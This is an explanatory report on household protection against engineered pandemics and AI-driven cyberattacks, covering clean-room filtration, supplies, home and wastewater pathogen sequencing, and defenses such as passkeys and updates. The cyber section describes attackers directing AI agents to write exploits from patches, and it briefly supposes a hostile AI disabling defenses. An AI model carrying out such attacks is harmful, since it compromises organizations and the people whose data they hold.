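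2. Purifiers and outgoing air remove particles at a rate of λ + S + L times the indoor concentration.
3. The indoor concentration settles where the two are equal. The room's protection factor, Z, is the outdoor concentration divided by the indoor one, so Z = (λ + S + L) / (S(1 − E) + L).

The table shows Z for a room with one air change an hour of filtered supply air and 1 eACH from a purifier, assuming HEPA filters that stop 99.99% of particles.

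| Air leaking in each hour | One HEPA filter on the intake | Two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 200 million |
| 0.1% of the room's volume | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 21 | 21 |

A second filter is almost useless unless almost no air leaks into the room. A purifier inside the room helps more because it also cleans the air that leaks in. With 1% leakage and a single intake filter, raising indoor cleaning from 1 to 10 eACH increases Z from 200 to about 1,100. In a 30-cubic-meter bedroom, reaching 10 eACH takes a purifier that delivers 300 cubic meters an hour.

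The second part of the calculation adds up what a person inhales in three places. If someone breathes b cubic meters an hour, the total is

C × b × [t₁/Z₁ + t₂/(Z₂P₂) + t₃/P₃],

where t₁ is the number of hours spent indoors without a respirator, t₂ the hours indoors with one and t₃ the hours outdoors with one. Z₁ and Z₂ are the protection factors of the rooms, and P₂ and P₃ those of the respirators. Going outside without a respirator makes P₃ equal to 1.

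If the room has a protection factor of 1,000, ten minutes outside without a mask adds as much exposure as 10,000 minutes inside, or almost seven days. The next table shows the average protection over a week.

| Trips outside during the week | Average protection factor |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| One of 10 minutes, no mask | 500 |
| 10 minutes every day, no mask | 126 |
| 10 minutes every day, respirator with a factor of 10 | 590 |
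| 10 minutes every day, respirator with a factor of 200 | 970 |

The better a room protects its occupants, the more of their exposure comes from trips outside. If the room had a protection factor of 20,000, ten minutes outside would expose them to as much as 139 days inside.

### How much protection is enough?

Published targets range from a 1,000-fold to a 100-trillion-fold reduction. Patel and colleagues assume an average of 10,000 pathogens per cubic meter over the first year, while the bacteria are still spreading. An unprotected person who breathes one cubic meter an hour would inhale about 88 million that year, so keeping the average number inhaled below one requires a reduction of about 100-million-fold.

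Horn's figure of 10¹⁴ is a million times higher. A factor of about 1,000 comes from assuming ten million bacteria per cubic meter, a level researchers have recorded in dust storms. Another factor of roughly 10 comes from counting all the air that enters a shelter for four people, and a factor of 100 comes from allowing only a 1% chance that even one bacterium gets in.

Researchers working on improvised clean rooms have a much lower target, a 1,000-fold reduction. At RAND's assumed concentration, someone in such a room would still inhale ten pathogens an hour. To keep the average number inhaled over a year below one, the outdoor air could contain only about one pathogen per nine cubic meters. Supporters of the target think concentrations might be that low in many places, especially early on, and that infection may take more than one bacterium. They also see it as a way to keep people alive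 until someone develops better protection or drugs. The target is reasonable as a first engineering goal, but it would be a mistake to tell households that a room that meets it is safe.

### From 30-fold to 1,000-fold

In rough early tests, researchers using only tape and towels reduced the particles that are hardest to filter about 30-fold. They hope that by the end of 2027 there will be tested instructions that let untrained households achieve at least a 1,000-fold reduction for a week. That target isn't quite comparable to the early result because it counts all particles up to 10 micrometers, and the larger ones are easier to stop. But it still looks like a big step, since the table above suggests that leaks would have to be around 0.2% of the room's volume per hour unless a strong purifier was running inside. *The Four Pillars* proposes a similar goal of a 1,000- to 100,000-fold reduction,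 with two weeks for people to prepare, and suggests investigating furnace fans and filters made from household insulation.

Most households couldn't easily check how clean their indoor air was. A $70 particle counter can measure concentrations over about a 500- to 1,000-fold range, so air that is 1,000 times cleaner than outdoors may read as zero.

The evidence for more elaborate shelters has gaps too. Horn cites 1970s tests at Los Alamos in which several HEPA filters in a row reduced plutonium dust by a factor of 10¹² on average and 10¹⁰ at worst. Patel and colleagues cite Los Alamos work as a sign that each extra filter helps less than the last. Both could be true, since the particles that pass the first filter are probably the hardest for the next one to catch. Patel and colleagues know of no shelter tested to a factor of 10⁸.

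Nobody appears to have published a test in which a family lived in an improvised clean room, which leaves several practical questions open:

- **Carbon dioxide.** Horn allows 40 cubic meters of fresh air per person per day, about twice what an adult breathes. Carbon dioxide would still reach about 1%, double the American workplace limit. A fan strong enough to pressurize a leaky room would supply far more air, but if it stopped, two resting adults in a sealed 30-cubic-meter bedroom would pass the limit in about four hours.
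- **Heat.** A resting adult gives off about 100 watts. If 100 cubic meters of outdoor air an hour had to carry away the heat of four people, the room would be about 12°C warmer than outside, though some heat would escape through the walls.
- **Power cuts.** Suppose a room with a factor of 1,000 leaks 10% of its volume an hour once the fan and purifier stop. A one-hour cut would add as much exposure as two normal days. Wearing respirators until the air was clean again would prevent most of it.
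- **Children.** Most respirators come only in adult sizes, and a toddler can't be relied on to follow an entry routine or keep away from the seals.

People can live in sterile rooms for a long time with enough help. David Vetter, a boy with a severe immune deficiency, spent 12 years in sterile enclosures. But he depended on people who could move about safely outside.

### How long could a household stay inside?

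Most homes rely on workers elsewhere for water, power and food. Patel and colleagues estimate that the United States has 16 million critical workers. They started with a 2007 estimate by a federal advisory council, which counted 12 million workers in the most critical jobs and 17 million overall, then raised the two counts by 10% for labor force growth and averaged them. Other estimates cited in *The Four Pillars* range from 12 million to 45 million.

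This uncertainty barely changes RAND's calculation that half of these workers would be infected after about 79 days in the fast scenario. It would take 77 days with 12 million workers and 84 days with 45 million. The speed of the final stage is more worrying, because the same formula puts the infected share at under 7% ten days before it reaches half. Services might run almost normally until shortly before they failed, although frightened workers could start staying home much earlier.

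In the fast scenario, a household might have to wait for a vaccine that arrives 130 days after detection at best. Over that time, four people would need about 300 kilograms of dry staples and about 2,000 liters of water, at the usual American emergency allowance of 3.8 liters per person per day. In the saturating scenario, Patel and colleagues expect no drugs or vaccines for at least a year. A year's supply would be about 830 kilograms of food and 5,500 liters of water, and the water alone would fill almost a fifth of the example bedroom.

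A failure of any one service could end the isolation.

| What fails | Fast scenario | Saturating scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The air at home stays safe, but water pumps, refrigerators and heating may stop | The clean room loses its pressure and filtration at once |
| Water | People can survive about three days after their stores run out, so they go out and mix with others | They face the same deadline, but the outdoor air is dangerous and they must boil or filter any water they find |
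| Food | Hunger forces people out within weeks | Hunger also forces them out, and crops may be dying |

The services also depend on each other. Farms need fertilizer, fertilizer plants need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel companies need transport and communications. A household with a year of food could still lose its clean room if a fuel delivery failed.

Workers would be much harder to protect in the saturating scenario than in the fast one, where they can remove their respirators outdoors or at home. In RAND's plan for the saturating scenario, workers spend an average of four hours a day outdoors, which requires a protection factor of about 15 million by the plan's own formula. (Patel and colleagues give 43.8 million, apparently because they used the wrong number of hours.) The best protective suit that Horn found had a factor of just over 50,000, enough for about five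 hours outdoors a year. A half-mask with a factor of 200 would allow only 72 seconds a year. If outdoor concentrations were thousands of times lower than RAND assumes, the suits would be adequate and the half-masks would allow at least brief trips.

Households could reduce their dependence on these workers. Horn suggests solar panels, batteries and a propane generator for electricity, and water from deep aquifers that surface contamination would take decades to reach. Materials and supplies for a six-person shelter would cost an estimated $46,400, or about $7,700 per person, not counting labor. Horn also recommends growing some plants indoors, mainly for vitamins. These wouldn't replace a food supply, so someone outside would still need to restore farming or produce food some other way before the household's stores ran out.

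## Can people detect a new pathogen for themselves?

Respirators, purifiers and stored food are most useful to people who know when to start using them. Home tests can show whether someone has one of several common viruses, but none can find a pathogen that nobody has described. Metagenomic sequencing can, at least in principle, and a portable sequencer now costs about as much as a laptop. But so few people are infected early in an outbreak that a household testing only itself would almost certainly find a new pathogen too late.

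### What each test can find

An antigen test is a paper strip with a line of antibodies that stick to one of a virus's proteins. If the sample contains enough of that protein, a colored line appears. PCR (polymerase chain reaction) copies a chosen stretch of genetic material. Short pieces of DNA called primers attach to the ends of the stretch, and an enzyme copies what lies between them. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles turn one copy into about a billion, which makes PCR much more sensitive than an antigen test. A sequencer reads whatever genetic material is in the sample in fragments called reads, which software compares with databases of known organisms.

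| Method | What it can find | Time | Cost | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home antigen test | Up to about five listed viruses | About 15 minutes | A few dollars | Following instructions |
| Home molecular test | One or a few listed viruses | Under an hour | $8–25, plus a reader for some brands | Following instructions |
| Laboratory PCR | Anything with matching primers | One to several hours | Thousands of dollars to equip a lab | Laboratory practice |
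| Metagenomic sequencing | In principle, anything with DNA or RNA | Hours in a hospital, a week or more for sewage | From about $1,000 for a starter kit | Laboratory and computing skills |

The prices of home molecular tests come from *The Utility of Home Molecular Virology* (Byers, 2026), which describes six years and about $45,000 spent testing one family's colds. According to Byers, molecular tests can detect an infection about a day before the person becomes very contagious. They also help catch the antigen tests' false positives, which Byers puts at about 0.2%. But the makers of the two main home molecular tests of the Covid years went bankrupt, and the $8 test isn't approved in North America. No simple home test covers rhinovirus, the most common cause of colds.

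Knowing that one is infected can protect other people. Members of Byers's household used to catch each other's colds about half the time. They almost never do now that Byers uses PCR tests to decide when a sick person can stop isolating. Byers found that people with a rhinovirus often still carried a lot of it when they felt mostly better. The family also uses masks, ventilation and ultraviolet light, so testing doesn't explain the whole improvement, but anyone who can afford a few tests could plausibly protect others this way.

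### Why a new pathogen gets past antigen tests and PCR

Both methods require somebody to have studied the pathogen already, because antibodies stick to a protein of a particular shape and primers attach to a particular sequence. SecureBio is an American biosecurity nonprofit that runs sequencing programs. Its *Metagenomics*, by the research scientist Alessandro Zulli, compares PCR to searching a document for one word and metagenomics to reading the document.

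PCR can miss even a known virus if the virus mutates in the part of its genome that the test targets. Byers recounts in *Post Archive 2023* that a home PCR test kept missing a cold virus because a single letter had changed where a primer should have attached. Zulli describes a more serious case, in which a new form of mpox had lost the whole segment that the existing test targeted. The outbreak began in September 2023, scientists identified the new form in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it came out in August 2024.

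Larger panels help only a little. bioMérieux's *WATCHFIRE Solution now available for wastewater monitoring in the United States* (2026) advertises PCR panels that check sewage for more than 40 pathogens in about an hour, but all of those pathogens are specified in advance. Patel and colleagues think a hospital panel for 22 respiratory pathogens would probably detect a new one only if it closely resembled one of the 22, and that an attacker might be able to design a pathogen the panel would miss. In an outbreak of something new, a negative home test would rule out only the viruses it tests for. Someone who took that result to mean they weren't infected could be worse off than if they hadn't tested.

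### Sequencing at the kitchen table

To look for a virus in a nasal swab with a sequencer, a home user has to break open the cells and virus particles, purify the genetic material, convert any RNA to DNA and attach adapter molecules before loading the sample. In Oxford Nanopore's portable sequencers, each strand passes through a tiny pore and changes an electric current, and software works out the strand's genetic sequence from those changes.

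Preparation can easily go wrong. Langenkamp's *How to sequence your DNA for <$2k* describes how a group of friends tried to sequence a human genome from finger-prick blood, using a $1,000 starter kit and an electric kettle in place of a $3,000 heating machine. Only 623 of the device's 2,048 pores worked, a hardware error ended the first of two runs, and a quarter of what they read was bacterial contamination. Langenkamp calls the results "basically useless for analysis." The group was also looking only for DNA. Influenza viruses and coronaviruses have RNA genomes, so anyone who skipped the step of converting RNA to DNA would miss them.

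Human genetic material is another obstacle. A single human cell contains about as many genetic letters as 200,000 coronavirus genomes, and a swab picks up many cells. When the blogger btnaughton sequenced saliva at home, over 99% of the reads were human or labeled *Escherichia*. The *Escherichia* reads actually came from lambda, a bacterial virus that laboratories commonly use as a control. A beginner could easily have concluded that the saliva was full of *E. coli*. Professionals have trouble with human genetic material too. In *Clinical validation of an optimised metagenomic nanopore sequencing method*, Sanderson, Dingle and colleagues name human genetic material and the cost of sequencing as barriers to routine use on nasal swabs.

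The sequencing machine itself is probably good enough. Patel and colleagues estimate that about one in a thousand reads from an infected person's swab comes from the virus. Langenkamp's two poor runs produced about a billion letters of genetic sequence, which is equivalent to a million reads of the length typical for a swab. If the swab were well prepared, about a thousand of those reads could come from the virus, which is more than enough to identify a known one. Swabs from people who carry little virus would yield far fewer.

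AI makes the analysis much easier. Tom's Hardware's *Biohacker claims to have sequenced their own genome at the kitchen table* describes someone who reports sequencing their genome with a $3,200 sequencer, a powerful desktop computer and Anthropic's Claude, for an estimated $1,100 per run. A human genome is easier to analyze than an unknown virus because the software has a reference to compare it with. But AI models can also interpret suspicious sequences. SecureBio (2026) gives frontier models the reads its software has flagged, access to a sequence database and written criteria, which has cut its human reviewers' work by about 80%.

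With similar help, a patient layperson could probably interpret good data in 2026, but getting it is still difficult. AI can't recover a virus that was lost during preparation, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that it may not help beginners much with the laboratory work.

Noses and laboratory chemicals contain plenty of harmless sequences that no database lists, so an unfamiliar sequence becomes alarming when it turns up in more and more people. Nobody can see that from a single household, even with perfect data.

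### How many people have to be sampled?

If a share p of the population is infected, the chance that a random sample of n people includes at least one infected person is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, which is about 3,000 people at a prevalence of 0.1%.

The next table instead shows how early a group of a given size could expect to include a case, assuming steady doubling, a perfect test and instant results.

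| People sampled | Prevalence at which the chance of including a case is 95% | Days before half are infected, doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 1.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | None | None |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 | 4 |
| 300 | 1% | 17 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 27 | 14 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 37 | 20 |

A family of four that took a perfect test every day would not have an even chance of including a case until about 16% of the population was infected. If infections doubled every three days, that would be five days before half the population was infected, and the family would learn of the outbreak by catching the disease. Testing 3,000 people spread across the country could give warning about 27 days ahead. An office or school of 3,000 would be a worse sample, because its members infect each other and could all escape an outbreak that was growing elsewhere.

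Even when a sample includes an infected person, the virus can be hard to detect. If a laboratory mixes 3,000 swabs and one comes from an infected person, only about one in three million of the genetic fragments it reads will come from the virus. The laboratory therefore has to read many millions of fragments to see the virus repeatedly.

Sewage sampling needs no volunteers, and one sample can cover a million people. But sewage contains so many other microbes that a respiratory virus makes up a tiny share of the sequencing reads. In *Sequencing Swabs*, Jeff Kaufman cites an estimate, based on municipal wastewater, that one read in 10 million would come from the Covid virus in a week when 1% of people caught it. For nasal swabs, the figure would be about one in 100,000 at the same infection rate.

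### RAND's proposed system

Patel and colleagues designed a national system for their silent scenario, in which infections double every 1.6 days without recognizable symptoms. They want to detect the pathogen before 1% of the population is infected, and assume that investigators would take notice after seeing the same 100-letter segment of an unfamiliar genome 100 times in a day. The expected number of sightings is

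a × N × I × 2^(−τ/d) × f.

Here a is the share of reads that would come from the pathogen if everyone were infected, N is the number of reads a day, and I is the share of people infected when the results arrive. The fourth term corrects for how much the outbreak grows during the τ days between sampling and results, if it doubles every d days. The last term, f, is the chance that a read from the pathogen contains the whole segment, which is about 0.3% for the short fragments that survive in sewage and 3% for the longer ones from swabs.

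Their headline recommendation is to sequence 145 billion short reads a day from airplane wastewater at ten major international airports, and 16 million long reads a day from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. Their worked calculation instead gives about 90 billion short reads and 515 million long reads. The calculation is the better guide because its figures follow from the formula. With only 16 million long reads, the system would produce about three sightings on average when 1% of people were infected, and wouldn't reach 100 until about a third were.

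The calculation gives rough costs of $131 million a year for the wastewater and $129 million for the swabs, which together come to about 76 cents per American. If the share of viral reads were as low as in Kaufman's example, the wastewater system would need about 900 billion reads a day, but the share may well be higher on airplanes. McLaren (2026) explains in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that success can depend less on who provides the sample than on how many other microbes hide the virus. In SecureBio's preliminary results, human viruses made up a much larger share of the reads from airplanes than from city sewage.

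Detection at 1% would come only nine days before half the population was infected. That is far too late to manufacture respirators or develop a vaccine. The warning would mainly help people, employers and governments that already had equipment in storage.

### What monitoring programs achieve now

CASPER, a network of SecureBio and university laboratories, is the largest American effort to sequence sewage without a list of targets. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents 1,206 samples that CASPER collected from 27 sites over two years. By March 2026, CASPER had published 1.3 trillion reads, about as many as RAND's worked example would require every two weeks. SecureBio's detection team, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, received a grant from Open Philanthropy that included $3.03 million for three large sequencing runs a week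 (Nucleic Acid Observatory, 2025). At the machines' nominal capacity, those runs would produce about 11 billion reads a day, an eighth of the 90 billion a day in RAND's example.

In one sewershed of more than a million people, CASPER found measles that matched a single case. SecureBio cautions that nobody has counted how many cases the network missed, so this result doesn't show how often it can detect a single case.

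Speed is a bigger weakness. CASPER's fastest result so far took seven days from sampling to notifying a local health agency, while RAND assumed two. If infections doubled every 1.6 days, the extra five days would raise the number of reads needed almost ninefold. SecureBio sees a way to cut the total to five days, and eventually to three with much more money.

SecureBio also pays field workers to collect nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston, because some respiratory viruses are scarce in sewage but easy to find in an infected person's nose, according to SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning*. The program, Zephyr, had collected over 16,000 swabs by March 2026. RAND's plan would collect that many in less than two days. Still, giving a swab takes only a minute or two, and it is one of the few ways an ordinary person can contribute directly to early warning.

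Government programs still test mainly for known pathogens. The American program that swabs arriving travelers can detect only these, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, because it uses targeted tests. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes PRISM, an English program that covers the wastewater of about 25 million people. PRISM tests for viruses such as influenza and norovirus. UKHSA is also trying out an untargeted method, but it wants to check that its new methods are reliable before using the data more widely.

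Recognizing a new pathogen also depends partly on software. CASPER's analysis covers known pathogens and signs of genetic engineering, such as a read that joins two sequences that don't occur together in nature. Patel and colleagues treat an algorithm that can spot a new natural pathogen as still to be developed. An engineered virus might therefore be easier to find than a new natural one, unless its designer avoided leaving such signs.

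### False alarms and privacy

A more sensitive system produces more false alarms. During the 2026 soccer World Cup, the company Biobot Analytics monitored wastewater at 14 American sites, covering about 14 million people. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that rubella appeared at only one site. The amount stayed flat, and the sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. An online search found a local facility that made rubella products, but the company couldn't confirm the source because nobody had a validated PCR test for rubella in wastewater.

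A new pathogen would be harder to identify than rubella, which is already known. Biobot's method pulls out sequences that resemble those of more than 3,000 known viruses, so it could miss a virus that was different enough. If investigators did find an unknown sequence, they would have no vaccine strain to compare it with and no test to confirm it, and they couldn't tell from the sequence alone how severe the disease would be.

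Health officials are reluctant to act on evidence like this. Zulli recalls telling them about measles in wastewater when the PCR test couldn't distinguish the virus from the vaccine. They replied, "That's not actionable," and Zulli thinks they were right, because public health agencies can't risk raising false alarms. Biobot reported worrying findings to its partners in under 12 hours on average, but the health departments then asked how sure they should be and what to tell the public.

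An individual can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a government, because wearing a respirator on the train for two weeks over a false alarm is far less disruptive than closing schools. But people can only act on such evidence if monitoring programs publish their results. Some do, including the wastewater-sequencing project Lungfish (2026), whose public dashboards show trends for individual pathogens by city. For most households, checking a dashboard like this is a more realistic way to get early warning than buying a sequencer.

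Privacy is a smaller problem for sewage than for swabs. Sewage from a million people reveals little about any one of them, though a sample from a single building could reveal a lot. A nasal swab contains the DNA of the person who gave it, and sequencing everything in the swab reads some of that DNA. Mixing the swabs before sequencing helps, because the laboratory then can't easily tell who was infected. Patel and colleagues also suggest using leftover samples from clinics, which would avoid the work of recruiting volunteers but might require patients' consent.

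### Testing everyone, all the time

Vitalik Buterin has proposed going much further, with "real-time passive testing" that would let people find out within hours that they were infected and would detect unknown viral sequences in the environment. He argues that with enough real-time sequencing, a biological weapon that spreads quietly could hardly reach the whole world unnoticed.

The environmental half of this proposal is realistic. It needs better software and a few hundred million dollars a year per large country, but it doesn't need most people to take part. Buterin's conclusion about quiet pathogens seems right if such a system works as quickly as RAND assumes and somebody responds.

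Detecting a new pathogen for oneself is much harder, and no existing device comes close to doing it. At RAND's prices, sequencing costs about $35 per swab, so swabbing every American once a day would cost about $12 billion daily. Testing for one known pathogen would be far cheaper, but somebody must first find and sequence the pathogen, then design, validate and distribute the test. SecureBio is exploring ways to shorten this process, which took seven months for the new form of mpox.

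False positives would also be common. If everyone took a daily test with the 0.2% false positive rate that Byers gives for antigen tests, about 680,000 healthy Americans would test positive every day. If 0.1% of people were infected, at least two-thirds of positive results would be wrong. A second, independent test could clear most of the healthy people. But testing would achieve little if people learned to ignore the alerts or couldn't afford to stay home. Buterin estimates that prompt quarantine would cut transmission threefold, or by two-thirds. That is impossible if fewer than two-thirds of infections lead to a test and isolation.

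Constant personal testing would also create a record of who is infected and when, which employers, insurers and governments might want to see. Keeping the results on the owner's phone would reduce this risk, but a warning system needs at least some of the data in one place. Buterin also requires that a hostile AI be unable to hack every country's defenses and disable them at once. A sensor network that reports through ordinary computers could not be trusted if those computers were hacked.

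## What can personal security measures do against AI-driven cyberattacks?

Personal measures can stop many attacks on someone's own accounts and devices, especially those that rely on stolen passwords or on flaws that already have a patch. They do much less against attacks on the organizations that hold people's data or run their services. The official warnings of late 2026 were mainly about attacks on those organizations.

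### How AI changed attacks in 2026

Attackers now use AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps, to do much of the work of breaking into computers. A person sets the goal, and the agent scans for weaknesses, runs hacking tools and uses the results to choose its next step, often against many targets at once.

In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency had seen no new techniques. The AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They also create a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so defenders can detect them easily, at least for now. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

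The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the campaigns described in the FBI's December 5 warning date from at least October and that people still direct them. Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, a free security-testing tool that attackers adopted within weeks of its July release. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but copies kept spreading. By late November, a count had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible online, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers.

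One attacker can now do a lot of damage quickly. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attacker who used a few hundred AI agents against print-management software on August 31. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim within four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The attacker used a cheap model whose weights anyone can download for free, so safeguards on the leading American models would not have prevented the campaign.

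Japan has the clearest figures. Companies there reported 303 cases of unauthorized access to personal data in September, about 10 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). In the first 16 days of October they reported 830, about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Some of these reports probably describe the same attack, because a breach at one cloud provider can affect many of its customers.

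The Japanese figures also don't show which attacks involved AI, although *Double Trouble* suggests that many did. The American and British agencies identify the AI tools but don't count the attacks. As of November 3, experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws coming to light, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. AI has clearly made attacks faster and cheaper, but nobody appears to have a good estimate of how many extra attacks it has caused.

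### Which defense stops which attack?

An attacker who wants someone's money or data can target that person or an organization they deal with. The person controls most of the defenses against a direct attack but very few of the organization's.

| Attack | Main personal defense | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Password stolen from another site | A different password for each account, or a passkey | Data the breached site held |
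| Fake login page | Passkey | Weaker ways of recovering the account |
| Exploit for a flaw with a patch | Automatic updates | The time before the update arrives |
| Exploit for a flaw without one | Hardened phone mode, memory protection, separate devices | Flaws that get past all of these |
| Malware that locks files for ransom | Offline backup | Publication of stolen files |
| Cloned voice asking for money | Calling back on a known number | Payments made before checking |
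| Breach of a hospital, bank or supplier | Almost none; a credit freeze limits later fraud | The data and the service |

### Updates and the race against exploits

A patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. This comparison used to take skill and time. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI framework built to turn patches into exploits.

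Attackers may not need the patch to build an exploit. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, gave an AI agent only a rough idea of where a flaw was, and it built a working exploit in under a minute (Cornelißen, *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, 2026). About ten minutes after he publicly posted the proposed fix, his server received probes for the same type of flaw. Such probes are common, so the timing could be a coincidence. But the fix was public for two weeks before the release, which would have given attackers plenty of time to build an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they handle flaws.

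Larger data sets also show very short delays. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers exploited 91% of flaws that had public demonstration code within 48 hours, and one of them within 35 minutes. Most flaws never get public exploit code, so the figure doesn't apply to the average patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* cites Google's threat researchers, who found that the average time from patch to first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. The estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning that on average attackers struck a week before the patch.

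If an exploit appears one day after a patch is released and the owner waits 14 days to update, the device is exposed for 14 − 1 = 13 days. The table repeats this calculation for other delays, including 87 days. That is the median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, according to a Moody's report covered in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

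| When the exploit appears | Days exposed if updated after 1 day | After 14 days | After 87 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days after the patch (2018 average) | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 1 day after | 0 | 13 | 86 |
| 7 days before (2025 estimate) | 8 | 21 | 94 |

At the 2018 average time to exploit, waiting two weeks to install a patch added no exposure. If an exploit appears one day after the patch, the same wait leaves the device exposed for 13 days, all of which automatic updates remove. If attackers have the exploit a week before the patch, the wait leaves the device exposed for 21 days. Automatic updates still remove 13 of them, but the owner can do nothing about the week before the patch except perhaps make the device harder to exploit in general.

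The 2025 average counts only flaws that attackers used, and a few that they exploited secretly for months can lower it a lot, so it doesn't mean that a typical patch comes a week too late. An unpatched device also won't necessarily be attacked. Anyone on the internet can probe a company server or a home router at any time, while a phone usually has to receive a message or open a web page first. The figures come mainly from attacks on organizations, so they probably overstate the danger to a phone whose owner updates a few days late.

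The number of patches is also growing. The developers of Linux, the system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, expects "two years of pretty scary disclosures" before AI makes software safer overall (Nolan, 2026, *'This isn't over'*). Nobody can keep up with so many patches by hand, so automatic updates are the most useful setting for most people to check. Automatic updates don't help a device whose maker has stopped supporting it. For this reason, the security researcher Ali Dehghantanha advises people to retire old phones, tablets and routers (Skinner, 2026, *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare's Warning Over AI Encryption*).

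### Why a fake site can't reuse a passkey

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of linked numbers called keys. The private key can sign a message, and the public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

1. When someone creates a passkey, their phone, computer or password manager makes a new pair of keys for that site. It stores the private key with the site's web address and sends the site only the public key.
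2. At each login, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser checks which address it is really connected to and looks for a passkey for that address.
4. The owner unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The device then signs the random number together with the address.
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and also checks that the number and address are the right ones.

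Suppose a criminal copies a bank's login page and hosts it at a slightly different address. The fake page can fetch a random number from the real bank and pass it on, but the browser finds no passkey for the fake address, so it signs nothing. Even if it did sign, the signature would contain the wrong address and the bank would reject it. The criminal can't reuse an old signature either, because the bank sends a new number for each login. Passwords and six-digit codes aren't tied to an address, so if someone types one into the fake page, the criminal can enter it at the real bank within seconds.

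In 2019, Google measured how well different login protections stopped attempts to hijack its users' accounts. Codes sent by text message blocked all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing (messages that lure many people to fake pages) and 76% of targeted attacks. Targeted attacks were therefore six times as likely as bulk phishing to get past the codes (24% compared with 4%). Physical security keys, which use the same method as passkeys, blocked all attacks of all three types. AI makes it easier to write a convincing message to each victim, so more people may now face targeted attacks, which text-message codes block least often.

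Passkeys protect only the login. Malware on a computer can steal the file that keeps a user logged in, and a criminal may be able to reset an account through a weaker recovery method, such as a text message. A user can also log in safely and then send money to a fraudster.

### Hardened phones and separate devices

Some attacks need no mistake by the victim, because a specially made image or message can exploit a flaw in the software that displays it, sometimes before anyone opens it. A device's hardened mode reduces how much software strangers can reach this way. Apple's Lockdown Mode, for example, blocks most message attachments, link previews, some web features and many calls from unknown people.

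The evidence for Lockdown Mode comes from spyware cases. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, reported that it had not seen a particular exploit succeed against an iPhone in Lockdown Mode. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few people use the mode and failed attacks are easy to miss. The mode disables some features, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a journalist or an official whom a government might target. For most other people, software updates and passkeys matter more.

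Memory protection barely inconveniences the device's owner. Microsoft and the developers of Google's Chrome browser have each traced about 70% of their serious security flaws to memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. With memory tagging, the processor gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags and attaches the same tag to the program's reference to that block. If the tags don't match when the program uses the reference, the program crashes, which stops the attack. An attacker who guesses the tag at random succeeds about one time in 16. An exploit that needs three correct guesses in a row works about once in 4,096 attempts, and each failure causes a crash that may alert someone.

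Recent iPhones have this protection on by default, and owners of recent Google Pixel phones can turn it on. Older phones can't use it, and it doesn't protect against other kinds of flaws, which is one reason for interest in formally verified software.

Keeping sensitive activities separate from risky ones limits the damage when an attack succeeds. Someone who uses an old laptop only for banking is unlikely to open a malicious game or attachment on it. A sandbox provides similar separation on one machine by limiting a program to the files and connections it needs. Sharing a password manager or cloud account between the banking laptop and a riskier device undoes much of the benefit, because malware on the riskier device may be able to reach the laptop through it.

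### Backups and cloned voices

Ransomware encrypts the victim's files, and the attacker demands payment for the key. Malware can't reach a backup drive that the owner disconnects after each backup. It can encrypt a drive that stays connected, and a synchronized cloud folder may upload the damaged files. With weekly backups, the owner loses at most seven days of work, or three and a half on average. Alternating between two drives also protects against an attack that begins while one is connected. Restoring a few files occasionally is a useful check that the copies work.

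Voice cloning software can imitate a relative from a short recording, and criminals can fake the caller ID number. The simplest check is to hang up and call the relative on a known number, because a criminal could answer only by controlling the real phone. Dehghantanha recommended the same when a caller claims to be from a bank, and warned that scammers would use the news about encryption to invent an "urgent security upgrade."

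A family can also agree on a secret phrase for emergencies. The phrase should be impossible to find online and changed after each use, because anyone who hears it can reuse it, unlike a passkey's signature. A frightened grandparent may forget to ask for it. Calling back is probably more reliable, but nobody appears to have measured how many frauds either check prevents.
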